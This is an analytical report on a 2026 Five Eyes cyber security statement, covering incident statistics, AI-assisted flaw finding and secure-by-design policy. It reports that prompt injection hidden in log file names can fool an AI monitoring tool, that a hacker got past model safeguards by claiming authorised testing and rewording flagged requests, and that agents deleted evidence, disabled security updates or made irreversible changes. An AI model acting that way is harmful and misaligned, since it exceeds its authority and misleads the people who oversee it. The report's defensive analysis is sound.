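ASD had already used the phrase "assume breach" in its technical guidance, as the principle that network designers should build each part of a network as if an intruder were already in the part next to it.

In December 2024, Horne said that the ability to continue and recover when attacks get through "is often overlooked". He discussed this in only one sentence, near the end of a speech mostly about the threat and the state of the UK's defences.

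Ten months later, after the attacks on JLR and the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, the UK NCSC put recovery in the foreword of its 2025 annual review. Horne wrote there that every organisation, from coffee shops to critical infrastructure, should plan how to operate without its IT and rebuild it quickly, The Independent reported. The review called this approach "resilience engineering", according to SC Media UK. A legal commentary on LexBlog (2025) advised business leaders to also make their suppliers plan, test and share the results.

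Shortly before the joint statement, Resilience Media summarised new UK NCSC guidance as advice on how to keep functioning "when – not if" something gets through. In the guidance, the NCSC called this preparation a leadership responsibility.

The wording became more certain. In 2024 Horne referred to "the occasions that attacks do get through", and in 2025 to what organisations should do "were an attack to get through". In 2026 the six agencies told leaders that breaches "will occur". The audience also grew, from network designers to boards in five countries.

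The joint statement is also less specific than the UK NCSC's 2025 advice. It doesn't mention keeping plans on paper, working without IT or testing suppliers, so a board that wants to know what to do would learn more from the earlier advice. Catriona Robinson, one of the six signatories, was a little more explicit in the release from New Zealand's NCSC, telling organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents, and for the resulting disruption to business.

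### What the incident counts say

The latest annual reports from the UK and Australia show different trends. The figures below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), Constantin and Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). The UK's reporting year ends in August.

| Measure | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| UK: incidents that needed the agency's support | 429 | 337 |
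| UK: nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |
| Australia: incidents the agency responded to | 1,253 | 1,524 |
| Australia: incidents affecting federal government or critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 |
| Australia: incidents affecting national security or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 |

The UK's count of nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, which is surprising after a year of warnings. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the four incidents a week that Horne reported in April, a rate that had held fairly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). More than 30 weeks of the reporting year had passed by then, so that rate would already have produced over 120 incidents, but the agency later counted 80 for the whole year. The UK NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, and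 until it explains the difference, it is unclear whether the fall is good news.

Australia's total rose by 271 incidents, or almost 22%, but some of the rise probably comes from better detection. ASD sent more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity, up almost 80% on the year before. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that these tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. One alert in May, about flaws in the web hosting software cPanel, went to 340 organisations and helped confirm more than 60 incidents. Without knowing how many incidents were identified through tip-offs the year before, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was a real rise in attacks.

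None of Australia's 1,524 incidents made essential systems unavailable, although ASD classed 40 as extensive. New Zealand's NCSC responded to three "highly significant" incidents in the first quarter of 2026, its first since the 2021/22 financial year, according to its *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). Three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

Officials disagree somewhat about AI's role. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, called AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" in the foreword to ASD's report, but these totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials were more cautious. They saw the surge in newly discovered flaws as a sign that the transformation was under way, though experts hadn't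 yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Horne warned of a "real prospect" that incidents would rise to unprecedented numbers in the coming months. More than four months after the joint statement, there was good evidence that AI was finding more flaws, but the official counts didn't yet show a wave of AI-driven breaches.

### Whether the message excuses weak prevention

Many breaches are still avoidable, but a chief executive who hears that they are inevitable might spend less on preventing them, or use the government's warning as an excuse afterwards. Five days before the joint statement, Horne said there were still "far too many significant incidents" made possible by organisations lacking the fundamentals, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The UK NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) describes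 those fundamentals as still the best way to repel many commodity attacks, which rely on widely available tools.

Most breaches can't reasonably be excused as inevitable. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote access service. Patches, strong logins and fewer exposed systems help against all of these. A director whose firm left a known flaw open for six weeks can't reasonably say that a breach through it was unavoidable.

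But prevention and preparation compete for money. Suppose the freight firm has a 20% chance each year of a breach that would cost £1 million, an average loss of £200,000 a year. Better logins and patching would halve the chance, and rehearsed recovery would halve the cost. Either one alone would save an average of £100,000 a year. Both together would save £150,000, so the second would add only £50,000. A firm with a small budget should therefore start with the cheapest measures of both kinds, such as turning on automatic updates and putting a copy of the backup key in the safe.

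Recovery also does nothing about stolen data. If the intruder copies the delivery records before the IT manager cuts off the laptop, the intruder will still have them after the firm restores its backup. A firm that spent its whole budget on recovery could be back in business on Monday, but its customers' addresses could still be sold. Only keeping intruders out, stopping them quickly or holding fewer records would protect the customers.

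## Using AI in defence

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies say that adversaries already use AI to move faster, and that "Defenders must do the same". The uses they name are finding vulnerabilities earlier, improving software, monitoring unusual behaviour and responding faster to incidents. They expect these uses to reduce the cost and impact of incidents, but they give no figures and don't say what kind of AI they mean.

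How an organisation can use AI in defence depends largely on whether it writes software. The maker of the freight firm's upload page can use AI to search its code for flaws and fix them. The freight firm doesn't have that code, so it would mostly use AI to watch its own network and respond to intruders.

### How the four uses work

Older scanning tools look for known patterns of bad code. An AI model can instead read the upload page's code, flag the possible file-name flaw, and try a test file on a private copy of the software. If the copy crashes, the flaw is real. The test matters because models also report plausible flaws that don't exist.

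The second use is for software makers to run the same search on every change before release. In a paper of 27 May on AI in cyber defence, ASD (2026) gives the example of a new feature that stores whatever users type without checking it. The code works and breaks no obvious rule, so ordinary checks would probably pass it, but an AI reviewer identifies how an attacker could misuse it.

Monitoring is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose the freight firm's systems record 100,000 events a day, and one harmless event in 1,000 looks suspicious. That produces about 100 false alarms a day, far more than one IT manager can investigate. An AI tool can look at events together. A login at 11 at night means little on its own, but it is much more suspicious if followed by an attempt to reach the database server. If the tool dismisses 95 of the 100 false alarms, the IT manager can check the rest.

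The AI tool might also dismiss a real attack. An intruder might cause this by hiding instructions to the AI in a file name that ends up in the logs, a trick called prompt injection. ASD therefore wants analysts to check the tool's findings and organisations to test the tool under realistic conditions.

During an incident, AI can gather the relevant logs, explain what probably happened and propose what to disconnect. It can also act by itself, but ASD would limit this to narrow, reversible actions that the organisation has approved in advance. The freight firm might let a tool disconnect one laptop at night but require a person's approval to shut down the booking system.

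The evidence is much better for the first two uses than for monitoring and response, where ASD relies on hypothetical scenarios and general descriptions. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one real case, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but one case isn't enough to establish how often such tools help or what they miss.

### How Mozilla found 271 flaws

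The best-documented success is the discovery of 271 Firefox flaws, described in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla's engineers had asked older models to read risky code and report problems, but the models raised too many false alarms. The engineers then built a harness, a program that lets a model run tests as well as read code. Many copies worked in parallel, each searching one file. The basic instruction was to assume that the code contained a bug, find it and build a test that demonstrated it.

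Engineers still had to remove duplicates, judge severity, write fixes and test them. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that Mozilla had a working attack. Its engineers generally rate flaws by the kind of crash they cause and don't build exploits, so that they can spend the time finding and fixing more flaws. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox.

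It's unclear how much of the increase from the 22 flaws the previous Claude model found is due to Mythos Preview, because Mozilla had also greatly improved its harness. Mozilla didn't publish the cost of the work or the share of reports that were false. No one knows yet whether Firefox is now harder for attackers to break into, which is the result that matters to its users.

According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could finally find them all. That would require Mozilla to remove defects faster than new code adds them. Its engineers plan to scan each change as it arrives, which would help, but they wrote that older defects remained.

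Mozilla had previously changed Firefox's design to close off one common route out of the browser's sandbox. In the logs, the models tried that route many times and failed. This one change had protected Firefox against a whole family of attacks, including ones that nobody had thought of yet.

### Why finding flaws is not enough

Suppose the company that makes the upload page has two programmers, and an AI model reports 60 possible flaws over a weekend. Checking each report takes half a day, half of the reported flaws are real, and each real flaw takes two days to fix. That is 90 days of work, or nine weeks for two people who do nothing else.

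The freight firm is no safer during those weeks, because the flaws are still in its software. It may be slightly less safe, since a thief could steal the list. When those weeks are over, customers still have to install the patches.

Project Glasswing has run into this problem on a large scale. Besides giving partners access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

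| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Each row is not always a subset of the one above, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check and had not yet reported many of the flaws that the firms had confirmed. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the "real" flaws also include duplicates and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix.

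In November, only about 12% of the reported flaws had patches. In May, Anthropic had counted patches for 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported, or 14%. It gave three reasons for the low figure: the usual 90-day period before publication was still in its early stages, some patches appear without announcement, and maintainers were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. There is no sign that repairs are catching up, although the May and November percentages cover different sets of flaws and many of the November reports may have been recent.

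*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives earlier totals of 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches, from about the end of August. Over roughly the next ten weeks, the models added nearly 12,000 possible flaws, while the number of patches rose by 208. That is 57 new possible flaws for every new patch, though some will turn out to be false or trivial.

Garrity also found that Claude overrated severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings will treat nearly everything as urgent, which makes it harder to prioritise when time is short. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for ranking vulnerabilities, but the maintainers' ratings came from outside the company.

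In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that the details haven't changed. But the fingerprint can't show whether the flaw is serious, so Schneier's objection still applies to most of the findings.

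Companies that search their own code can fix it much faster. Anthropic reported that customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it launched its Claude Security tool. Most of those customers didn't have to persuade a volunteer to make the repair, and neither did Mozilla, which also had a large staff.

### A cheap trial in the British government

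A pilot described in the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* is more relevant to organisations that lack Mozilla's expertise. In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to scan code that the government had already published. The teams chose their own methods. One team passed each set of code through six AI agents, each checking the work of the one before, and then had a person check every line of the results.

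They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. In the most serious example, a stranger could make the government's automated system run commands by hiding them in a comment on a public code page. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that attackers had used any of the 407.

The £13,000 leaves out staff time, which was probably the larger cost. If checking and fixing each weakness took half a day on average, the work would have taken more than 200 working days. Some of the weaknesses were already known and under control, and the government didn't say how many were critical. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how many weaknesses the same specialists would have found in a month without AI.

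The organisers concluded that the set-up mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Mozilla, however, found that each better model improved its whole process. Both agree that a model needs a well-designed system around it and people to check the results.

### The agencies' earlier cautions

The statement is more enthusiastic about AI than most of what its signatories published in the weeks before it. On 1 May, all six agencies issued joint guidance on agentic AI, systems that plan and act on their own to pursue a goal. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use such systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access.

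Two of its examples are about security work. In one, a company lets an agent change files on every computer to install patches. A dishonest employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes evidence that investigators would need. In the other, an agent told to keep systems running turns off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies recommend that people approve any action that would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

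Ten days later, the UK NCSC warned that finding vulnerabilities could make an organisation less secure if it had no process for handling them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The agency pointed out that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025, but CISA added only about 400 newly exploited ones to its catalogue, of which about 40 were zero-days when attackers first used them. Most organisations would therefore gain more from patching known flaws than from looking for new ones.

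Those figures predate Mythos Preview, but they still support the UK NCSC's advice for the freight firm, which can install a patch this afternoon but can't repair somebody else's software. A second NCSC post, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), advised organisations to make sure they could handle the basics before attempting anything more ambitious.

Government bodies in Australia and New Zealand received the clearest advice on what to do first. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a mandatory Australian advisory put security fundamentals first and AI adoption in the medium term. The advisory told government entities that they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected. On 4 June 2026, *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era*, from New Zealand's NCSC, adopted the same position for that country's government.

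Two weeks later, New Zealand's NCSC set conditions for organisations that still wanted to use AI to look for flaws. It said they should preferably run the model in a test environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and check whether using it would send their source code to an outside company. They should also fix the causes of whole classes of flaws instead of repairing each flaw separately, as Mozilla did when it closed off the route out of its sandbox.

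Some officials were keener on using AI. On 30 April, ASD wrote that the fundamentals would no longer be enough and that organisations should use AI for defence "where appropriate". Paul Chichester, the UK NCSC's director of operations, said that models were helping the British government find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

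### Whether the advice fits together

The request to use AI in defence is mostly consistent with the earlier warnings, which are about particular mistakes: giving an agent too much power, finding more flaws than staff can fix, and buying an advanced model while known flaws remain unfixed. An organisation can avoid all of these and still use AI. The six agencies asked for AI tools in security operations, which could be as simple as an alert-sorting feature in a product an organisation already owns. They did not tell leaders to buy a frontier model or let agents run their defences.

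Using AI to respond quickly to incidents is harder to reconcile with the May guidance. AI saves the most time when it acts without waiting for a person, but disconnecting a company's systems isn't low-risk, and security logs are often sensitive. A firm that followed the joint guidance literally could hardly use agentic AI during an incident. ASD's paper of 27 May offers a workable compromise by limiting AI to narrow, reversible actions, but the June statement doesn't mention it.

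ASD didn't relax its advice on agents after signing the statement. In July, it recommended giving agents in cyber defence more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grew, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. In August, ASD (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user wanted, then couldn't reverse the change. ASD again told people to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

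The statement also doesn't make clear whether AI or basic security should come first. The signatories tell leaders that defenders "must" use AI, and a few lines later that success will come from getting the basics right, not from having the most tools. A board with money for only one project this year can't tell from this which to choose, although a sentence from the Australian advisory would have answered the question.

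Most organisations should do the basics first. An AI tool that warns the freight firm about its unsupported gateway adds little if nobody has the time or money to replace it. The firm can still turn on AI features in its existing products if they take almost no staff time. A company that writes software should start using AI to search its code for flaws now, provided it can fix what it finds, because finding flaws in its own products is one of the basics for that company.

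### Who could comply in June 2026

Few organisations could use the strongest models when the agencies made their request. Even with its planned expansion, Project Glasswing would cover only about 200 organisations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the added organisations were in more than 15 countries. Those that announced they were taking part included security companies such as Tenable and large firms such as BT and Hitachi, according to SecurityWeek. The freight firm had no realistic chance of joining.

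Fable 5 was not a substitute. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, and customers couldn't use it at all after the US government's order of 12 June.

A capable software company could have started using AI to find flaws without access to the strongest models. Anthropic wrote in May that publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mozilla had found serious flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 before it received Mythos Preview. ASD noted in April that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws.

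The British pilot spent £13,000 on model fees, which suggests that fees weren't the main barrier either. Skilled people were harder to find. The pilot's best results relied heavily on experts who could divide the problem into parts and recognise a false alarm. The freight firm's one IT manager already has patches to install and backups to test. RUSI expects that, in the short term, many organisations will adopt AI mainly through frontier AI companies' tools.

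A firm that buys such a tool has to judge the vendor's claims. ASD's paper includes questions to ask vendors, such as what measured improvement the AI has produced in real use and what happens when it fails. The freight firm could also test whether the tool raises an alert when someone tries to reach the database server from a dispatcher's laptop in the evening.

### Access since then

Defenders now have much better access to the strongest models, though direct access is still limited to selected organisations. After the US government lifted its export controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newer model as available to vetted organisations through verification programmes. Security teams can also apply to use advanced cyber capabilities on more widely available models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

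Other organisations can benefit without using a Mythos model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Anthropic was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, and that customers on its Enterprise plans could use the model to scan their own code. The company behind the upload page could scan its code with Mythos 5 if it bought an Enterprise plan, while the freight firm would have to wait for a security supplier to offer a product that includes the model.

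Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. The credits target the right problem, since maintainers have thousands of reports waiting. But they pay for more AI use, and many maintainers have too few people to review the results.

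## What was asked of software makers, and who was asked for nothing

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies ask much more of organisations that use software than of the companies that make it. All five numbered actions are for users. The agencies give makers one core principle, that security by design and by default "must become standard practice – not an aspiration", and include them in the closing appeal with the words "including vendors". The call to use AI also mentions better software, which is mostly a job for makers. The agencies use the phrase "whole-of-society response" in one heading, but address only boards and executives under it.

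### What the principle means in practice

Secure design can prevent flaws like the file-name one in the freight firm's upload page. Suppose the maker wrote the page in C, an older programming language that relies on the programmer to check the size of data. The program sets aside memory for a 255-character name. If the programmer left out the check and someone sends 400 characters, the program copies them all, and the last 145 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may include the address of the next instruction, so an attacker who chooses those characters well can make the server run other commands.

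A memory-safe language such as Rust, Java or Go normally checks the length automatically, so the same careless programmer's page would stop with an error when it received the long name. An attacker might crash the page but couldn't take over the server this way. Like Mozilla's change to Firefox's design, the language protects against a whole class of flaws. It doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as showing one customer another customer's forms.

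Default passwords are a simpler problem. If the maker of the warehouse camera gives every camera the same password, anyone who reads the manual can log in to every camera whose owner never changed it. The maker can instead give each camera its own random password, or require the installer to choose a strong one before the camera works. Either change protects even customers who never open the manual. According to JD Supra, CISA urged makers to get rid of default passwords in a December 2023 alert.

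### The 2023 argument for moving the burden

In April 2023, all six agencies behind the statement made a much stronger case to software makers, together with the FBI and the German and Dutch cyber agencies, among others. In CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), they called for products designed so that customers would not have to "constantly perform monitoring, routine updates, and damage control". They objected that makers had relied on fixing flaws after the sale and leaving customers to install the patches at their own expense, but in 2026 the six agencies asked those customers to patch faster.

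The two positions are compatible, since the agencies accepted in 2023 that well-designed products would still have flaws. But they had been far more specific with makers, asking them to write plans for safer products and to stop charging extra for security features such as detailed logs. They also wanted to end the "hardening guide", a list of settings that customers must change to make a product safe. Instead, they wanted makers to ship products with safe settings and explain the risk of loosening each one.

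The 2023 guidance also advised customers to set security criteria for what they buy, and to have a senior executive approve any exception in writing and report it regularly to the board. The June 2026 statement was aimed at these executives, but the agencies left this advice out.

CISA's leaders argued at the time that advice to users could never be enough. Brandon Wales, its executive director, said nobody could deal with 18,000 new vulnerabilities a year one at a time and company by company, according to Axios' *Big Tech companies sign CISA pledge to improve security practices* (2024). His argument is stronger now, because the number of new CVEs passed 40,000 in 2025. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly, then CISA's director, pointed to 13 "unforgivable" software defects that the research organisation MITRE identified in 2007. Ten were still on MITRE's 2024 list of the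 most dangerous weaknesses.

### Promises and laws since then

In May 2024, 68 companies signed CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, promising to work in good faith for a year towards seven goals, including fewer default passwords and easier patching. Six months later, 248 companies had signed, and CISA adviser Jack Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" reports of concrete progress, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. That is equal to about 6% of the signatories, though they still had at least six months left.

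By April 2025 about 300 firms had signed, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Two months later, when the first companies' year was over, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies. The list was probably incomplete, because it left out Google, whose work Easterly had praised.

Some companies made useful changes. Amazon Web Services said that since April 2024 nearly 700,000 customers had turned on multi-factor authentication for the first time, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said customers then installed more patches. It is unclear how much of this was due to the pledge. Amazon's security chief said the company was already "well aligned" with the goals on the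 day it signed.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted them as regulation in disguise. By late April 2025, one of the programme's three senior advisers had left and the other two had announced their departures. A speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing sided with the industry, saying the initiative had worked because it was voluntary. That may explain the number of signatures, but not why so few progress reports followed.

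The UK took a voluntary approach as well. DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice*, first published in 2025, has 14 principles for companies that sell software to businesses. One is to give customers at least a year's notice before support ends, which would have given the freight firm time to budget for a new VPN gateway.

The European Union chose to legislate, and since 11 September 2026 its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are using. If the maker of the upload software learned of such an attack at 9 on a Monday morning, the deadlines in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* would require an early warning by 9 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

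The maker sends its report to a national incident response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, normally gets a copy at once (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Reporting should help authorities spot attacks earlier, but it doesn't remove the flaw.

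The Act's design rules apply from 11 December 2027. New products must then have safe default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Where applicable, they must also install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. These rules are close to what the agencies' principle would require if it were law.

| | CISA's pledge | UK code | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
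| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding on makers that sell in the EU |
| Who checks | Customers and the public, from companies' own reports | The maker, by self-assessment; a certification scheme is in development | National authorities |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Timing | One year from signing | No deadline | Reporting from September 2026, the main design rules from December 2027 |

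The Act is weaker for now than it appears in the table. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII*, a law firm's annotated copy of the text, shows that the article on fines applies only from 11 December 2027, so for 15 months makers must report but can't be fined under the Act if they don't. The text published by the European Union also exempts products already on the market by that date from the design rules unless the maker substantially modifies them, so those rules won't make the freight firm's old gateway more secure.

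A maker that keeps selling an old design after that date has a harder problem. *Position* (2024) points out that complex industrial software, unlike a mobile app, can't be rewritten from scratch. The water company's pump controller probably runs software of this kind.

### Nothing specific for AI developers or governments

AI developers are vendors too, so the closing appeal loosely includes them. But the agencies don't ask them to test models for hacking ability before release, check who is using the models, or give software makers early access. The agencies also don't announce any law, funding or new service from their own governments. The closest they come is calling their existing sharing of threat information "critical to our collective security".

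Governments have asked AI developers for more than this. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including on product safety and model security, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Three months after the Five Eyes statement, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and secure.

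This is probably partly because cyber agencies mostly give advice, while ministers and parliaments make the rules for AI companies. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, noted that the statement followed US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model. So the US government was willing to restrict an AI developer, but did so through a different department.

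This explains the lack of new rules but not the lack of requests, since the same agencies had asked software makers for a long list of changes in 2023 without any power to enforce them. The agencies haven't explained the omission. Politics may have played a part, since agencies from five countries had to agree on the text and American companies had already resisted CISA's pledge.

### The argument from open-weight models

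Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber security policy, offered a better explanation in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), published on the legal website Lawfare four days after the statement. He thinks the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict AI's offensive capabilities to benign users. If he is right, they would see little use in asking AI developers for stronger safeguards, and a strong reason to prepare everyone else.

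The statement doesn't mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. One of the agencies, ASD, had come close to raising the issue on 30 April, when it wrote that it was no longer safe to assume that hostile actors would be many months behind the frontier.

Uren's main example was the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, released in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. Independent evaluators found it competitive with both on structured cyber security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren accepted that attackers couldn't yet simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that experts gained the most from such models. That limit was weakening a month later, when Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once.

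Uren also doubts that safeguards on closed models work well. The security firm OALABS obtained the files of a hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing, and the two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. Uren believes the same hacker could now do as well with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6, but he cites no test of this.

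The case shows how hard it is for a model to tell a criminal from a legitimate tester by their requests alone, but rules for developers might still help. The hacker sent his requests to models run by Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company could have asked for proof that his targets had agreed to the tests. A rule requiring such proof might have stopped him, at least until he switched to a model he could download.

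Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He is probably right in the long run, but a delay would still be useful. AISI estimates that open models lag by at least four months, which is nearly three times the 43 days that organisations typically took to patch a flaw under attack. Restricting the strongest models could give software makers time to fix flaws and users time to install the patches, if both use that time.

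### Whether law would achieve more than advice

There is a good economic case for making software companies liable for the harm caused by flaws in their products. Suppose the upload software has 5,000 customers, and rewriting the risky part in a memory-safe language would cost its maker £300,000. Every emergency patch costs each customer £200 in staff time and lost bookings, or £1 million altogether, which is more than three times the cost of the rewrite. The maker pays none of that £1 million, so without liability it has little financial reason to spend the £300,000.

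Easterly compares today's software to cars before seat belts, when people blamed drivers for deaths that better design could have prevented. She wants customers to demand safer products, which is difficult for the freight firm because it can't inspect the code it buys. Liability would put pressure on the maker even if no customer knew what to ask.

Another argument for rules on AI developers is that only a few companies build frontier models, so a government can inspect them far more easily than it can persuade every freight firm to patch faster. The obvious gap in this approach is open-weight models from other countries.

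Liability could drive out small software makers, or volunteers who maintain widely used free software. The EU has partly allowed for this by exempting organisations that support open-source projects from the Act's fines. Fines also don't compensate the victims of a breach, and the Act's group actions are on behalf of consumers, so the freight firm would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

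The agencies haven't answered the case for liability or AI rules. Since they emphasise a timescale of months, they would probably reply that users must act whatever the law does. The EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and the main design rules will apply more than three years later. Even if a perfect law passed tomorrow, the freight firm would still have to patch its upload page and replace its gateway.

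This inferred reply would justify the five actions for users, but not asking so little of makers, because a request needs no legislation. In the same three pages, the agencies could have asked makers to turn on automatic updates and give a year's notice before ending support, and told boards to put both terms in their contracts. The freight firm can still ask for these terms when it buys its next gateway. Small customers have little bargaining power, which is why the 2023 guidance advised organisations to coordinate such demands with others in their industry.

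## Whether the statement added anything to earlier guidance

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies say their five practical actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Old advice can become urgent if the risk grows enough to change what organisations should do.

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in the freight firm's upload software 45 days before the next quarterly round of patches. Installing the patch early would cause two hours of downtime, compared with 50 hours from a successful attack.

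| Chance of a successful attack per day (invented) | Chance over 45 days | Average downtime from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.2% | 1.1 hours | Wait |
| 0.1% | 4.4% | 2.2 hours | Patch early, but only just |
| 0.5% | 20% | 10 hours | Patch early |

The advice to patch early is equally old in every row of the table, but following it is only worthwhile once the daily risk has roughly doubled. A board therefore needs some idea of how much the risk has grown, and the agencies don't give one.

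### Six sets of guidance compared

The agencies' March 2024 fact sheet on the hacking group Volt Typhoon is the oldest document worth comparing, because they also wrote it for leaders and already described cyber risk in it as a core business risk. The others all date from the 11 weeks before the statement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published one notice on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and another on 30 April. New Zealand's NCSC also issued guidance in April. The UK NCSC published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* in May, and CISA issued its directive on patching in June.

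| Document | Audience | Threat | How specific | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon fact sheet, March 2024 | Leaders of critical infrastructure | One Chinese state-sponsored group | Fairly: which logs to ask about, how to vet suppliers, whom to call | Report incidents immediately | Advice |
| ASD's notices, April 2026 | Organisations of every size | AI that finds and exploits flaws | Fairly: "patch every day", with references to technical manuals | None | Advice |
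| New Zealand's guidance, April 2026 | Senior leaders and network defenders | AI that finds and exploits flaws | Fairly: questions for leaders, a checklist for defenders | None | Advice |
| UK NCSC's post, May 2026 | All organisations, mainly their security teams | A rush of patches for flaws found with AI | Fairly: an order of work, from the edge of the network inwards | None | Advice |
| CISA's directive, June 2026 | US federal civilian agencies | Flaws that attackers exploit, perhaps faster with AI | Very: four questions decide the deadline for each flaw | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade | Binding |
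| The statement, June 2026 | Boards and executives in general | Faster and easier attacks of all kinds | Barely: five actions without figures | None | Advice |

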